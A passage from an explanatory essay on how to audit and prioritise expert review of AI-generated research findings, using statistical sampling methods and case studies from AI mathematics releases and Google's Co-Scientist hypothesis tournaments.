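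Medical researchers call a closely related problem *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

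Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan seems to detect 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But five of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which suggests about 50 cancers among all 400 patients with normal scans. The same scaling gives about 67 cancers among all patients with abnormal scans, so the scan detects only about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

The corrected figure depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 had included two cancers instead of five, it would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. A laboratory that checks a few apparently safe findings and sees no errors could be falsely reassured in the same way.

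A correction like this also needs every kind of finding to have some chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because people may always make the same decision about cases they find easy. A strict confidence threshold deliberately rules out review for findings above it, and reweighting the other findings cannot replace the missing evidence. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers only if every kind of finding has some chance of review and the recorded information accounts for which cases have known outcomes. Otherwise, it gives only a range. Choosing some reviews at random from all findings satisfies both conditions.

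### How large must a random audit be?

The laboratory could reserve ten of its 50 weekly reviews for findings drawn at random from those the routing rule would leave unread. After six weeks, it would have 60 audited findings. If the error rate is r, the chance that n random findings contain no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. If the experts find none, the laboratory can put a 95% upper confidence limit of about 5% on the error rate.

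If n random audits find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 audits, or 30 weeks at ten a week, provided that none finds an error. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the experts would have only a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 300 findings. A single error would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

The imaginary laboratory would get less clean results. With 40 reviews left for the least confident findings, the experts would catch about 16 errors and leave 66 among the other 960 findings, a rate of 6.9%. They should find about four errors in 60 audits, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 16%. That interval is narrow enough to rule out that the unread findings are almost error-free, but too wide to show much else.

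The audit's ten random reviews would catch 0.7 errors a week, while ten reviews of the lowest-confidence findings would catch about four. With the audit, the laboratory would therefore let through about three more errors a week, but it would know roughly how many it misses.

The limit rises further if experts miss some errors. If they notice only 80% of them, finding none in 60 audits puts the limit at about 6% instead of 5%. Combining six weeks of results makes sense only if the AI system and the questions stay much the same. After a major update to the model, earlier audits could be a poor guide to its new output.

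A laboratory can detect miscalibration with fewer audits by sampling only from the group of findings it suspects. In the earlier example, 7% of the 600 most confident findings were wrong, although the system reported 2%. This miscalibration would raise the error rate among all unread findings from 6.9% to 10%, and the laboratory would need about 460 audits across them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it audited only the most confident group, about 100 would be enough.

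Random audits can also help retrain the routing rule, but they should not replace the targeted reviews. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) studied how the US tax authority chooses returns to audit. A model that learned only from randomly selected audits recovered between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less than one that also learned from targeted audits. Targeted cases contain more examples of what the model needs to recognise, although random cases are better for measuring the error rate.

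Researchers already use software to help decide which papers to leave unread when they compile *systematic reviews*, which try to gather every study on a question. The software ranks papers by likely relevance, and people read down the list until they decide to stop. *When to stop reviewing* describes one way to choose that point, which is to read a random 100 of 10,000 papers first. If five are relevant, the whole collection contains an estimated 500 relevant papers. But the 95% interval runs from about 160 to 1,130, so a team that stopped after finding 500 could have missed more than half of the relevant papers.

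*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) proposed statistical rules for when to stop screening, because reviewers otherwise did not know how much they had missed. Many teams still do not report how they decide when to stop. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded papers that nobody read. Of these, 57 did not state their stopping rule, and only seven discussed the possible bias.

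### Learning more from each review

A laboratory doesn't have to choose between reviewing the most doubtful findings and giving every finding the same chance. In *weighted sampling*, doubtful findings have a higher chance of review, and each result counts in proportion to how many findings it represents. Suppose the laboratory uses all 50 reviews this way:

| Stated confidence | Findings | Reviewed at random | Each error counts as |
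|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 98% | 600 | 18 | 33 |
| 90% | 300 | 18 | 17 |
| 60% | 100 | 14 | 7 |

If the experts find no errors in the top group, two in the middle and six in the bottom, the estimated total is 0 + 33 + 43, or 76, close to the true 82. In a typical week, the weighted plan's estimate would be off by about 31 errors, compared with 38 for a simple random sample of 50, which would have to grow to about 73 reviews to be as precise. The weighted plan would also catch about eight errors a week, compared with four for the simple random sample of 50, but experts would catch 20 by reading only the bottom group.

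The model's predictions for unread findings also contain information. In *prediction-powered inference*, experts check a random sample, and the difference between their verdicts and the model's predictions corrects the model's average over everything. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate as

estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (true answer − prediction) in the checked sample

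Suppose the system's confidence scores imply that 8.2% of all findings are wrong. Experts audit 200 random findings, for which the scores imply 7.5%, and find that 9.5% are wrong. The scores were two points too low for the audited findings, so adding two points to 8.2% gives a corrected estimate of 10.2% for all findings. This is higher than the audit's 9.5% because the random sample happened to contain findings that the scores rated as slightly less likely to be wrong than average.

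The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the model is badly wrong, provided that the sample is random and the model did not train on it. The benefit depends on how well the model predicts. Angelopoulos and colleagues took datasets with known answers, hid most of the answers and counted how many they needed to establish a result:

| Result to establish | Checked answers alone | With predictions | Saving |
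|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Certain chemical changes to proteins are more common in regions without a fixed structure | 799 | 316 | 60% |
| More than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms | 449 | 189 | 58% |
| Part of the Amazon rainforest was lost between 2000 and 2015 | 35 | 21 | 40% |
| A gene's median activity in yeast is above a given level | 900 | 764 | 15% |

The protein predictions came from AlphaFold, and the galaxy answers came from Galaxy Zoo volunteers. Treating all the predictions as true gave the wrong answer in every application, usually with misleadingly narrow error margins. In the AlphaFold case, it greatly overstated the link between the chemical changes and the protein regions.

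The imaginary laboratory would save less, because its scores are poor predictors of which individual findings are wrong. Even perfectly calibrated scores, used this way, would reduce the number of audits by only about 17%. A poor model can make the estimate less precise than one from the audit alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the predictions by an adjustable weight. With a suitable weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human answers alone.

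*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines this correction with weighted sampling, giving each case a higher chance of expert review when its predicted error is larger. The estimate starts with the model's prediction for every case. For each case that an expert checks, the method adds the difference between the true answer and the prediction, divided by that case's chance of review. Ideally, that chance would be proportional to the typical size of the model's error. Since nobody knows this size in advance, the method estimates it using the model's uncertainty or a second model that predicts the errors.

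Zrnic and Candès tested the method on data whose answers they already knew. To reach the same precision on the AlphaFold question, it needed over 75% fewer experimental structures than a method without predictions, and 20–25% fewer than prediction-powered inference. The same two reductions were 70–85% and about 25% in a survey about US politicians, and around 80% and over 60% on census data about age and income.

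These savings depend on how well the model predicts its own errors. If it gives a wrong finding almost no chance of review, experts will usually not see that finding, but if one does, it will carry an enormous weight. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the plan with random sampling, so that every case keeps a reasonable chance of review. In one test, a model trained on only ten examples made active sampling worse than random sampling. Retraining the model as answers arrived solved the problem.

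All these methods estimate an overall rate or relationship and do not identify which unread findings are wrong. They also work best when many cases share one question. A laboratory that wanted separate error rates for geometry, number theory and combinatorics would have to decide how many reviews to give each field and which findings to sample within it. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026), which combines information from related estimates, leaves how to divide a limited budget among them to future work.

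## What happened when AI produced more mathematics than experts could read?

Mathematicians have already had to choose what to read from large batches of AI findings. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on 700 problems from an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The collection marked all of them as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, explain that they had too few experts to judge every answer, so they narrowed the pile in stages:

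| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Problems that Aletheia attempted | 700 |
| Answers that its AI verifier passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians, mostly from other fields, kept | 27 |
| Answers that specialists found correct for the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions among those | 4 |

The non-specialists worked quickly and accepted that some of their judgements would be wrong. Their screening raised the share of useful answers in the pile from 6% to 48%, which saved the specialists a lot of reading.

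These figures can't show how many correct answers the AI verifier rejected. Even if mathematicians had read a random 60 of the 488 rejected answers and found none correct, about 20 of the 488 could still have been correct, which is more than the whole project found.

The team graded 200 of the 212 answers and set aside the other 12 as ambiguous. It found 63 technically correct and 137 fundamentally flawed, so the AI verifier had passed more than two-thirds of the graded answers wrongly. Experts also disagreed at times. When five mathematicians graded a proof that appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without spelling them out, four accepted it and one rejected it, and discussion did not resolve the disagreement.

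Feng and colleagues published the failures alongside the successes, on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. Few announcements of AI mathematics do this. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not", which leaves readers unable to work out a success rate.

### Why meaning and novelty took longest

Only 13 of the 63 correct answers addressed the question Erdős intended. The other 50 solved a different version of the problem, often a trivial one. Nobody had given Aletheia the website's definitions, so when a technical term had several legitimate meanings, it often used the wrong one. Other problems contained copying mistakes. In one case the website had copied Erdős's wording faithfully, but his wording was flawed, which the team learned only by consulting outside experts. A referee who checks a proof line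 by line can easily miss this kind of mistake because each line is correct.

Another reason novelty was hard to check was that an earlier solution could be in any paper from the past century, perhaps in different terminology, whereas an error in a proof is on the page. For Erdős's problems, "open" often meant only that a mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered one of the problems, apparently without its authors noticing. Another problem closely resembled a question from the 2012 contest that selected China's olympiad team.

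At one stage, the team counted nine new solutions the AI had found by itself. That number fell to four as the team searched further and showed the results to outside experts and then to the public. Every reduction came from sorting out the literature, not from errors in the mathematics. The team's experts thought none of the four deserved its own research paper.

A perfect proof checker would have cut the 200 graded answers to 63, but specialists would still have had to find the 13 useful ones among them. A routing rule for mathematics therefore needs some estimate of whether an answer addresses the right question, as well as a confidence score for the argument.

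### What a computer-checked proof settles

Kallel and El Louadi separate three questions that people tend to merge when they call a proof "verified": whether each step follows from earlier ones, whether the theorem captures what mathematicians wanted to know, and whether the result is new and important. A computer can settle the first question. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that software can check, a small program called the *kernel* accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic.

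An accepted proof is correct, but it is a proof of the *formal statement*, the theorem as somebody wrote it in Lean. That statement can differ from the intended one in ways that are easy to miss. Flyspeck, a project that produced a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, bounded the density of spheres inside a ball of radius r by

π/√18 + c/r

Kallel and El Louadi report that Flyspeck's theorem allows a different constant c for each packing, whereas the intended theorem requires a single c for every packing. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant". The kernel would accept a valid proof of either.

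The gap also appears in counts of solved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI agent that searched for Lean proofs of 353 formal statements based on Erdős problems. It resolved nine statements from seven problems. The agent clearly solved four of those problems. The answer to another depended on what "density" meant, and two remained open because the agent had settled only some parts or a variant.

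### The May and August releases

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected grids to be essentially the best arrangement and the number of such pairs to grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements that beat this limit by a fixed power of n.

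On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the argument, which they had checked themselves. They traced its main ideas to earlier work in number theory and algebra. One of the five, Timothy Gowers, indicated he would recommend the result to *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. The five must have seen the proof beforehand to publish on the day of the announcement, so experts reviewed the May result before its release.

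On 1 August, OpenAI released ten results, each with a Lean proof. It took responsibility for the proofs' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and invited mathematicians to put the results in context. Finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, according to the announcement as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The project's records listed the formal work as "agent-reviewed", and Kallel and El Louadi conclude from this that no human specialist had compared the formal statements with the original questions.

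The kernel had checked the proofs, so a person needed to read only the formal statements. Kallel and El Louadi measured the statements at 55.6 kilobytes, about a quarter of 1% of the proofs' 20.6 megabytes.

But the statements were harder to read than their length suggests. Mathlib, Lean's main shared library, contains many standard definitions that specialists have already examined. OpenAI's files imported it but often wrote their own versions of the important concepts, 218 definitions in all for 38 theorem statements:

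| Subject of the formal statement | New definitions |
|---|---:|
| Spherical codes | 60 |
| Closest vector problem | 40 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 |
| Ramsey numbers | 3 |
| Non-sofic groups | 3 |

The file on the closest vector problem, a question about how hard certain computations are, defined its own Turing machines (idealised computers) and its own version of NP, a basic class of problems. A reader has to compare each of these definitions with the usual one. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that reading the Connes file would take an afternoon, but that someone who knows both Lean and the specialised algebra would need days to judge its definitions.

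### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The mathematician Alain Connes conjectured that, for a certain class of infinite groups, an algebra built from a group contains enough information to recover the group. Groups in this class have infinite conjugacy classes, which roughly means that each element other than the identity has infinitely many variants within the group. They also satisfy a rigidity condition called property (T). A counterexample would be two different groups in the class with the same algebra.

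OpenAI's August release included an infinite family of such counterexamples. Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups did not have infinite conjugacy classes. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other readers found an apparent mistake in the critique's group theory. The critique appeared to be machine-generated, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. On 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi still considered the dispute unresolved.

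The Lean proof is enough to reject this particular charge. Kallel and El Louadi themselves say that the formal statement includes the condition on conjugacy classes and defines it in the standard way. The kernel accepted a proof of that statement, so the groups constructed in the proof satisfy the condition. The open question was whether the file's other definitions were also standard.

The definition of property (T) shows what checking them involves. Property (T) concerns all the ways a group can act on Hilbert spaces, which generalise ordinary space and may have infinitely many dimensions. The Lean file covers only Hilbert spaces up to a certain size, and Kallel and El Louadi leave it to an expert to decide whether this matters. It doesn't matter for the countable groups in Connes's conjecture, because if such a group lacks property (T), the failure already occurs on a Hilbert space well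 within the file's limit. A specialist can see this in minutes, but a reader from another field might not realise there was anything to check.

*ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a separate counterexample to Connes's conjecture: two different groups with the same algebra. Zhou constructed it with much help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, and had a draft of the proof on 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's construction and OpenAI's use the same general principle but different groups, so the conjecture would be false even if one of OpenAI's definitions turned out to be unusual.

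In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reports on the ten August results. By 10 September, no confirmed error in a main result remained. They noted that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's infinite family, which is a stronger result than Zhou's pair. The reports came from their own project, and three of the ten results had only one report each, so the paper is a useful record of objections but not a complete review.

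Checking the objections also took work. One objection was that a proof about quantum games contained a reversed condition. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, turning the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the project withdrew it after somebody looked at the original. AI can produce objections as easily as proofs, and an expert may need as long to resolve a false objection as a real one.

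Kallel and El Louadi attribute the different receptions of the May and August results to a lack of expert readers in August. Their comparison relies heavily on the Connes dispute, which concerned only one of the ten results. Sienicki and Sienicki report that other mathematicians soon used the August construction of non-sofic groups to produce new examples. Another paper proved a much stronger version of the result on the closest vector problem. Mathematicians took up the August results less smoothly than the May result, but several attracted serious readers within weeks.

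### Can a machine check what a statement means?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can ever take over the job of comparing a formal statement with the original question. A computer could compare the two only if somebody first wrote the question formally. But then somebody would have to check that this second formal version matched the question, and so on. The chain ends only when a person decides that some formal text means what mathematicians had in mind. The argument comes from a 1988 paper in which Fetzer made a similar point about computer programs and the physical machines that run them.

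This shows that no formal proof can establish the match. A language model, as well as a person, can read the ordinary question and the Lean statement and estimate whether they agree. An expert's verdict is also fallible, and the Erdős and Kepler examples show that experts can get the wording wrong. Kallel and El Louadi add that the tests for such models depend on earlier human judgements. The same is true of Galaxy Zoo's classifiers, which were still useful.

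Current tools cannot replace the expert. *Autoformalisation* is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language such as Lean. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn that a translation can pass all of Lean's checks, and even be proved, while changing the meaning of the original. They describe FormalAlign, a model that scores how well a formal statement matches its source. They think such scores may reduce the work of review but cannot establish that the two versions are equivalent.

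Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, which tests AI systems on 68 unsolved conjectures, shows how researchers now divide this work. Existing formal libraries supplied 50 of the statements, and software translated the other 18. Bloom, who runs the collection of Erdős problems, then checked each of the 18. A program called Comparator accepts an AI system's proof only if it proves exactly the statement on file, with the same definitions and no extra assumptions. This stops a system from substituting an easier theorem, but it doesn't catch errors in the statement on file. In the August release, by contrast, OpenAI had supplied both the statements and the proofs.

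A laboratory could send experts the statements with low alignment scores, along with a random sample of the rest. It would first need to know how often the scores are wrong on research-level statements. Computers can also reduce the experts' work. Two people or models could translate a question separately, and Lean could check a proof that their versions are equivalent. This check would catch many slips, though not a misreading that both translators shared.

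### October's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The problems were in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it had results on about 9% of them. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases.

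The number of manuscripts alone would overwhelm ordinary refereeing. The First Proof trial needed about 30 referees for 39 short solutions. At that rate, reading every October manuscript twice would take more than 500 referees, and one of those manuscripts is 199 pages long.

Lean reduces what experts have to check for part of the release. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. For those 300, an expert has to check the formal statement and judge the result's importance, but does not have to check the proof. For the other 419, an expert has to read the whole argument. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

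Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some should be easy to confirm. The 199-page manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never ruled them out. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. In August, the Connes statement had taken 223 lines and 22 new definitions.

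Once experts have checked a definition in a formal library, they don't have to check it again for every theorem that uses it. This is a strong argument for building shared definitions before they are needed. At a Harvard summit in October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry recommended that subject experts guide the construction of reusable formal libraries, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

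### Errors, repairs and later proofs

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper. An expert who started with either of those two could have spent days checking a result that the sign error had already invalidated.

Other results in the release also depend on one another. One manuscript shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results in the release. Four other manuscripts cite the zeta-function result. A citation map of the release would therefore be an easy way to identify what experts should read early, especially where a heavily used result has no Lean proof.

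By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs. Together with the withdrawals, that makes 17 corrections, about 2% of the manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research of this difficulty. The 2% is a poor estimate of the error rate, though, because after four days people had read only a small part of the release.

A closer reading of another set of papers found many more mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, the error-finding system from Nie and colleagues, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, although the main conclusions survived revision. Case studies tend to feature striking examples, and these eleven preprints are not a random sample, but they suggest that a low count of known errors may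 reflect a lack of thorough checking.

Repeated checks by similar AI systems may not help much. In another case from the same paper, one model repaired a proof after OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof. As with the Space Warps volunteers, approvals from similar models are not independent evidence, because the models can miss the same errors.

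Later work can also confirm a result without anyone rereading its proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models in November to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis puts all the relevant zeros on a single line, so it implies October's weaker result about where zeros cannot be. If an expert had spent October checking only whether that result was true, the computer-checked proof would have made that work unnecessary six weeks later. Understanding the October argument could still be worthwhile if its methods apply elsewhere.

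### Who read what first

Nobody seems to have set an official reading order for the October release. Mathematicians mostly began with problems they already knew. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) listed the results he expected to follow most closely, largely in his own field of theoretical computer science. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, and she started reading the proof on the day of the release.

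The manuscript came with a Lean proof, so Moshkovitz's difficulty was understanding it. She compared it to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and found it impossible to read without help from AI. When she asked a model for the properties of one central device, it had to combine claims from all over the paper. The citations were often irrelevant. If one of the best-qualified readers in the world struggles this much, the time a review takes depends heavily on how well the finding is written. A laboratory could reduce that time by having its models rewrite proofs for people before asking anyone to read them.

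Personal interest is a reasonable way to assign papers to reviewers, because it matches papers with people who know the subject and are willing to spend time on it. But it favours famous problems, and an unformalised lemma that several other papers depend on may attract no reviewers.

### What the advisory group asked for

OpenAI had foreseen some of these difficulties. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, the company disclosed that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about creating an advisory board. They instead formed an independent group of nine, AGMAI, whose members include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Another member, Hairer, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that members receive no payment and accepted no restrictions beyond ordinary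 confidentiality.

AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release AI-generated mathematics and received more than 600 replies. Its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If companies do obtain significant results, the group wants them released responsibly. It also restates a long-standing norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

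Capucci (2026) summarised the advice online and highlighted the point that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models. That could also ease the shortage of reviewers, because a mathematician who asks a model a question already understands the question and has a reason to read the answer. Zhou worked roughly this way on Connes's conjecture, guiding the model and then checking the result.

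According to Aaronson, the October release followed the group's recommendation. OpenAI published the results but had produced them with an unreleased model, a practice the group had asked companies to stop. The release also fell well short of the authorship norm. Aaronson wrote the next day that people had read and understood almost none of the proofs.

Other groups face the same choice on a smaller scale. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) released proposed solutions that its own team could not digest, on the grounds that other mathematicians should have access to them. It kept them out of the usual stream of research papers and urged people to digest a solution before building on it. Readers can at least tell these solutions apart from work that somebody has understood.

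### Missing credit for earlier ideas

Understanding a proof includes finding out which of its ideas are already known. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an idea from its training data without citing the source. When Aletheia rediscovered published solutions to Erdős problems, the researchers searched its reasoning logs and found no sign of direct copying, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed the ideas indirectly during training.

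A Lean proof doesn't solve this problem, since the kernel doesn't check where an argument came from. The August results included new lower bounds on the difficulty of computing the permanent, a function of a table of numbers. Reviewers thought the proofs were very likely correct, but they asked for a more careful account of what was new. The general techniques already existed, and the new part was the constructions that made them work for the permanent.

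The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) asks authors who use AI to search for the sources behind a result, and to say so when they cannot identify them. The five mathematicians did this work for the unit distance result before it was announced. Doing the same search for hundreds of results at once would also take a lot of experts' time. Software could help by suggesting related papers, but somebody who knows the field still has to decide whether an old remark contains the new idea.

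### Is reading these proofs a good use of attention?

One objection to such releases has roots in a 1979 paper by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that a theorem becomes trustworthy through a social process in which mathematicians read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. They thought computer-checked proofs of programs would never go through this process because they would be too long and dull for anyone to read.

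Kernel-checked proofs have weakened their argument about correctness. Nobody will read 17.4 million lines of Lean, but mathematicians can still know that the theorem follows. Their argument about readers still applies. A proof that nobody understands gives mathematicians a true statement but few new methods, and making it understandable takes up the time of people who could be doing other work.

The Association for Human Mathematics complained more bluntly about the October release, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson rejects this as a reason to hold back. He argues that open problems are there for anyone to solve, including a company, and that a ban could not be enforced once ordinary subscribers have models of similar ability. He also sees no public benefit in leaving problems unsolved to protect mathematicians' careers. But he thinks human understanding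 should stay at the centre of the subject, and he expects that people who understood all 372 results would find many new uses for the ideas.

Aaronson's reply is convincing on whether companies may solve open problems, but it still leaves unpaid experts to read the solutions. A mathematician can ignore most of the 372 results, but not one that settles the main question in their own field, because it changes which problems are still worth working on. A company that spends perhaps a few hundred dollars on a result can create weeks of reading for the few people able to explain it. OpenAI could have reduced this work by publishing in smaller batches, using library definitions where they existed, and paying specialists to write readable versions of the results that others depend on most.

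## How are AI-generated hypotheses chosen for laboratory tests?

Biologists need an experiment to test a hypothesis, whereas mathematicians can usually judge a proof by reading it closely. Expert reviewers in laboratory science therefore mainly decide which hypotheses are worth testing, and AI systems now do much of the sorting before the experts see them.

### A tournament of hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's system chooses hypotheses. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. One agent generates hypotheses, partly by staging debates, and another criticises them using web search. A ranking agent then runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs and picking a winner each time. Other agents group similar ideas, look for patterns in the wins and losses, and use those patterns to improve the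 stronger hypotheses, which re-enter the tournament. The scientist can add ideas or change direction along the way.

The tournament produces *Elo ratings*, a system borrowed from chess:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and K limits how far one comparison can move a rating. With K = 32, a common value in chess, a hypothesis rated 1,200 gains 24 points by beating one rated 1,400, but only 8 by beating one rated 1,000.

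*CytoCoScientist* (2026), which describes a similar system for biology, explains that these systems use a tournament because nobody can directly measure the quality of an untested hypothesis. The rating records how often a language model preferred a hypothesis to its rivals. It ranks the hypotheses but doesn't estimate their probability of success, so a laboratory can use it to choose ten hypotheses to test but not to decide whether the tenth is worth testing. Even in a weak batch, the best hypothesis will get a high rating.

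Language models have biases when they judge hypotheses, such as favouring one because of its position in the comparison. Gottweis and colleagues reduced this bias by having the ranking agent work through a scientific debate before choosing.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's best hypotheses rose as the system spent more time computing. On 15 of the harder goals, its ideas eventually received higher ratings than the best guesses of the experts who had set the goals. But the ratings came from Co-Scientist's own tournament, so the result shows that its hypotheses improved by its own measure.

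The experts' opinions were less clear-cut. For 11 of the goals, they ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other AI models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a system ranked at random would average 2.5 and would do at least as well more than a third of the time. Co-Scientist also received the highest marks for novelty and impact, 3.64 and 3.09 out of 5. The experts were judging untested ideas, and those they rated highly could still fail in the laboratory.

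### Five targets for liver fibrosis

Peltz's liver experiment put the system's choices next to an expert's. Google DeepMind describes it as a test of three drugs against two. In fact, as Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, report, the system and Peltz chose proteins to target, and the team then tested drugs that block them. All the targets affect how cells switch genes on and off:

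| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | 1 | Reduced fibrosis |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | All three reduced fibrosis |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | No benefit, and toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | No benefit |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | No benefit |

The team tested the drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. The successful HDAC drug, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer, so a clinical trial could start sooner.

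This is a very weak comparison of human and machine judgement. If the same five targets had been assigned at random, three to the system and two to Peltz, the system would have received both successful ones 30% of the time. BRD4 also had three chances to succeed, while each of Peltz's targets had one. A 2015 paper had already proposed BRD4 as a target for liver fibrosis, so the system made a good choice from the literature but did not produce a new idea.

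The experiment provides even less evidence about the ranking, because the team didn't test targets that Co-Scientist had placed near the bottom, which might have worked just as well. For the leukaemia drugs, scientists reviewed the system's proposals and chose which ones to test, so the successes reflect their judgement as well as the ranking.

Gottweis and colleagues report laboratory support for Co-Scientist's hypotheses in three areas of biomedicine. These results show that the system can produce hypotheses worth testing, but three chosen cases can't establish its success rate. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) adds that this work and a rival system's results, published the same day, cover only biology and mostly simple hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that".

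### A question with a hidden answer

In one of the three cases, researchers avoided waiting for an experiment by asking the AI a question they had already answered but not published. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. These elements build their own protein shells but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to enter a new cell. Penadés's team had spent years working out how the same elements came to appear in many different species. According to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the team chose a question they had already answered because answers to a new one might have taken years to validate.

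Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations. The top-ranked one matched the team's finding that the elements take tails from different phages, which lets them enter different species.

Co-Scientist could draw on a 2023 paper in which the team had shown that the elements take tails from phages. At the time, the researchers thought the tails had to come from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found that the elements could also pick up tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist therefore had to infer only this last step, which was still valuable because the team itself had taken time to reach it.

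Putting the right answer first is some evidence of good ranking, but a random ordering of those five explanations would have done so one time in five. The method is more promising than this single result, because most laboratories have unpublished findings that they could use the way Space Warps uses simulated lenses. If scientists collected ten such questions and gave the system five possible answers to each, including the right one, random ordering would put the right answer first on about two questions. It would do so on five or more only about 3% of the time.

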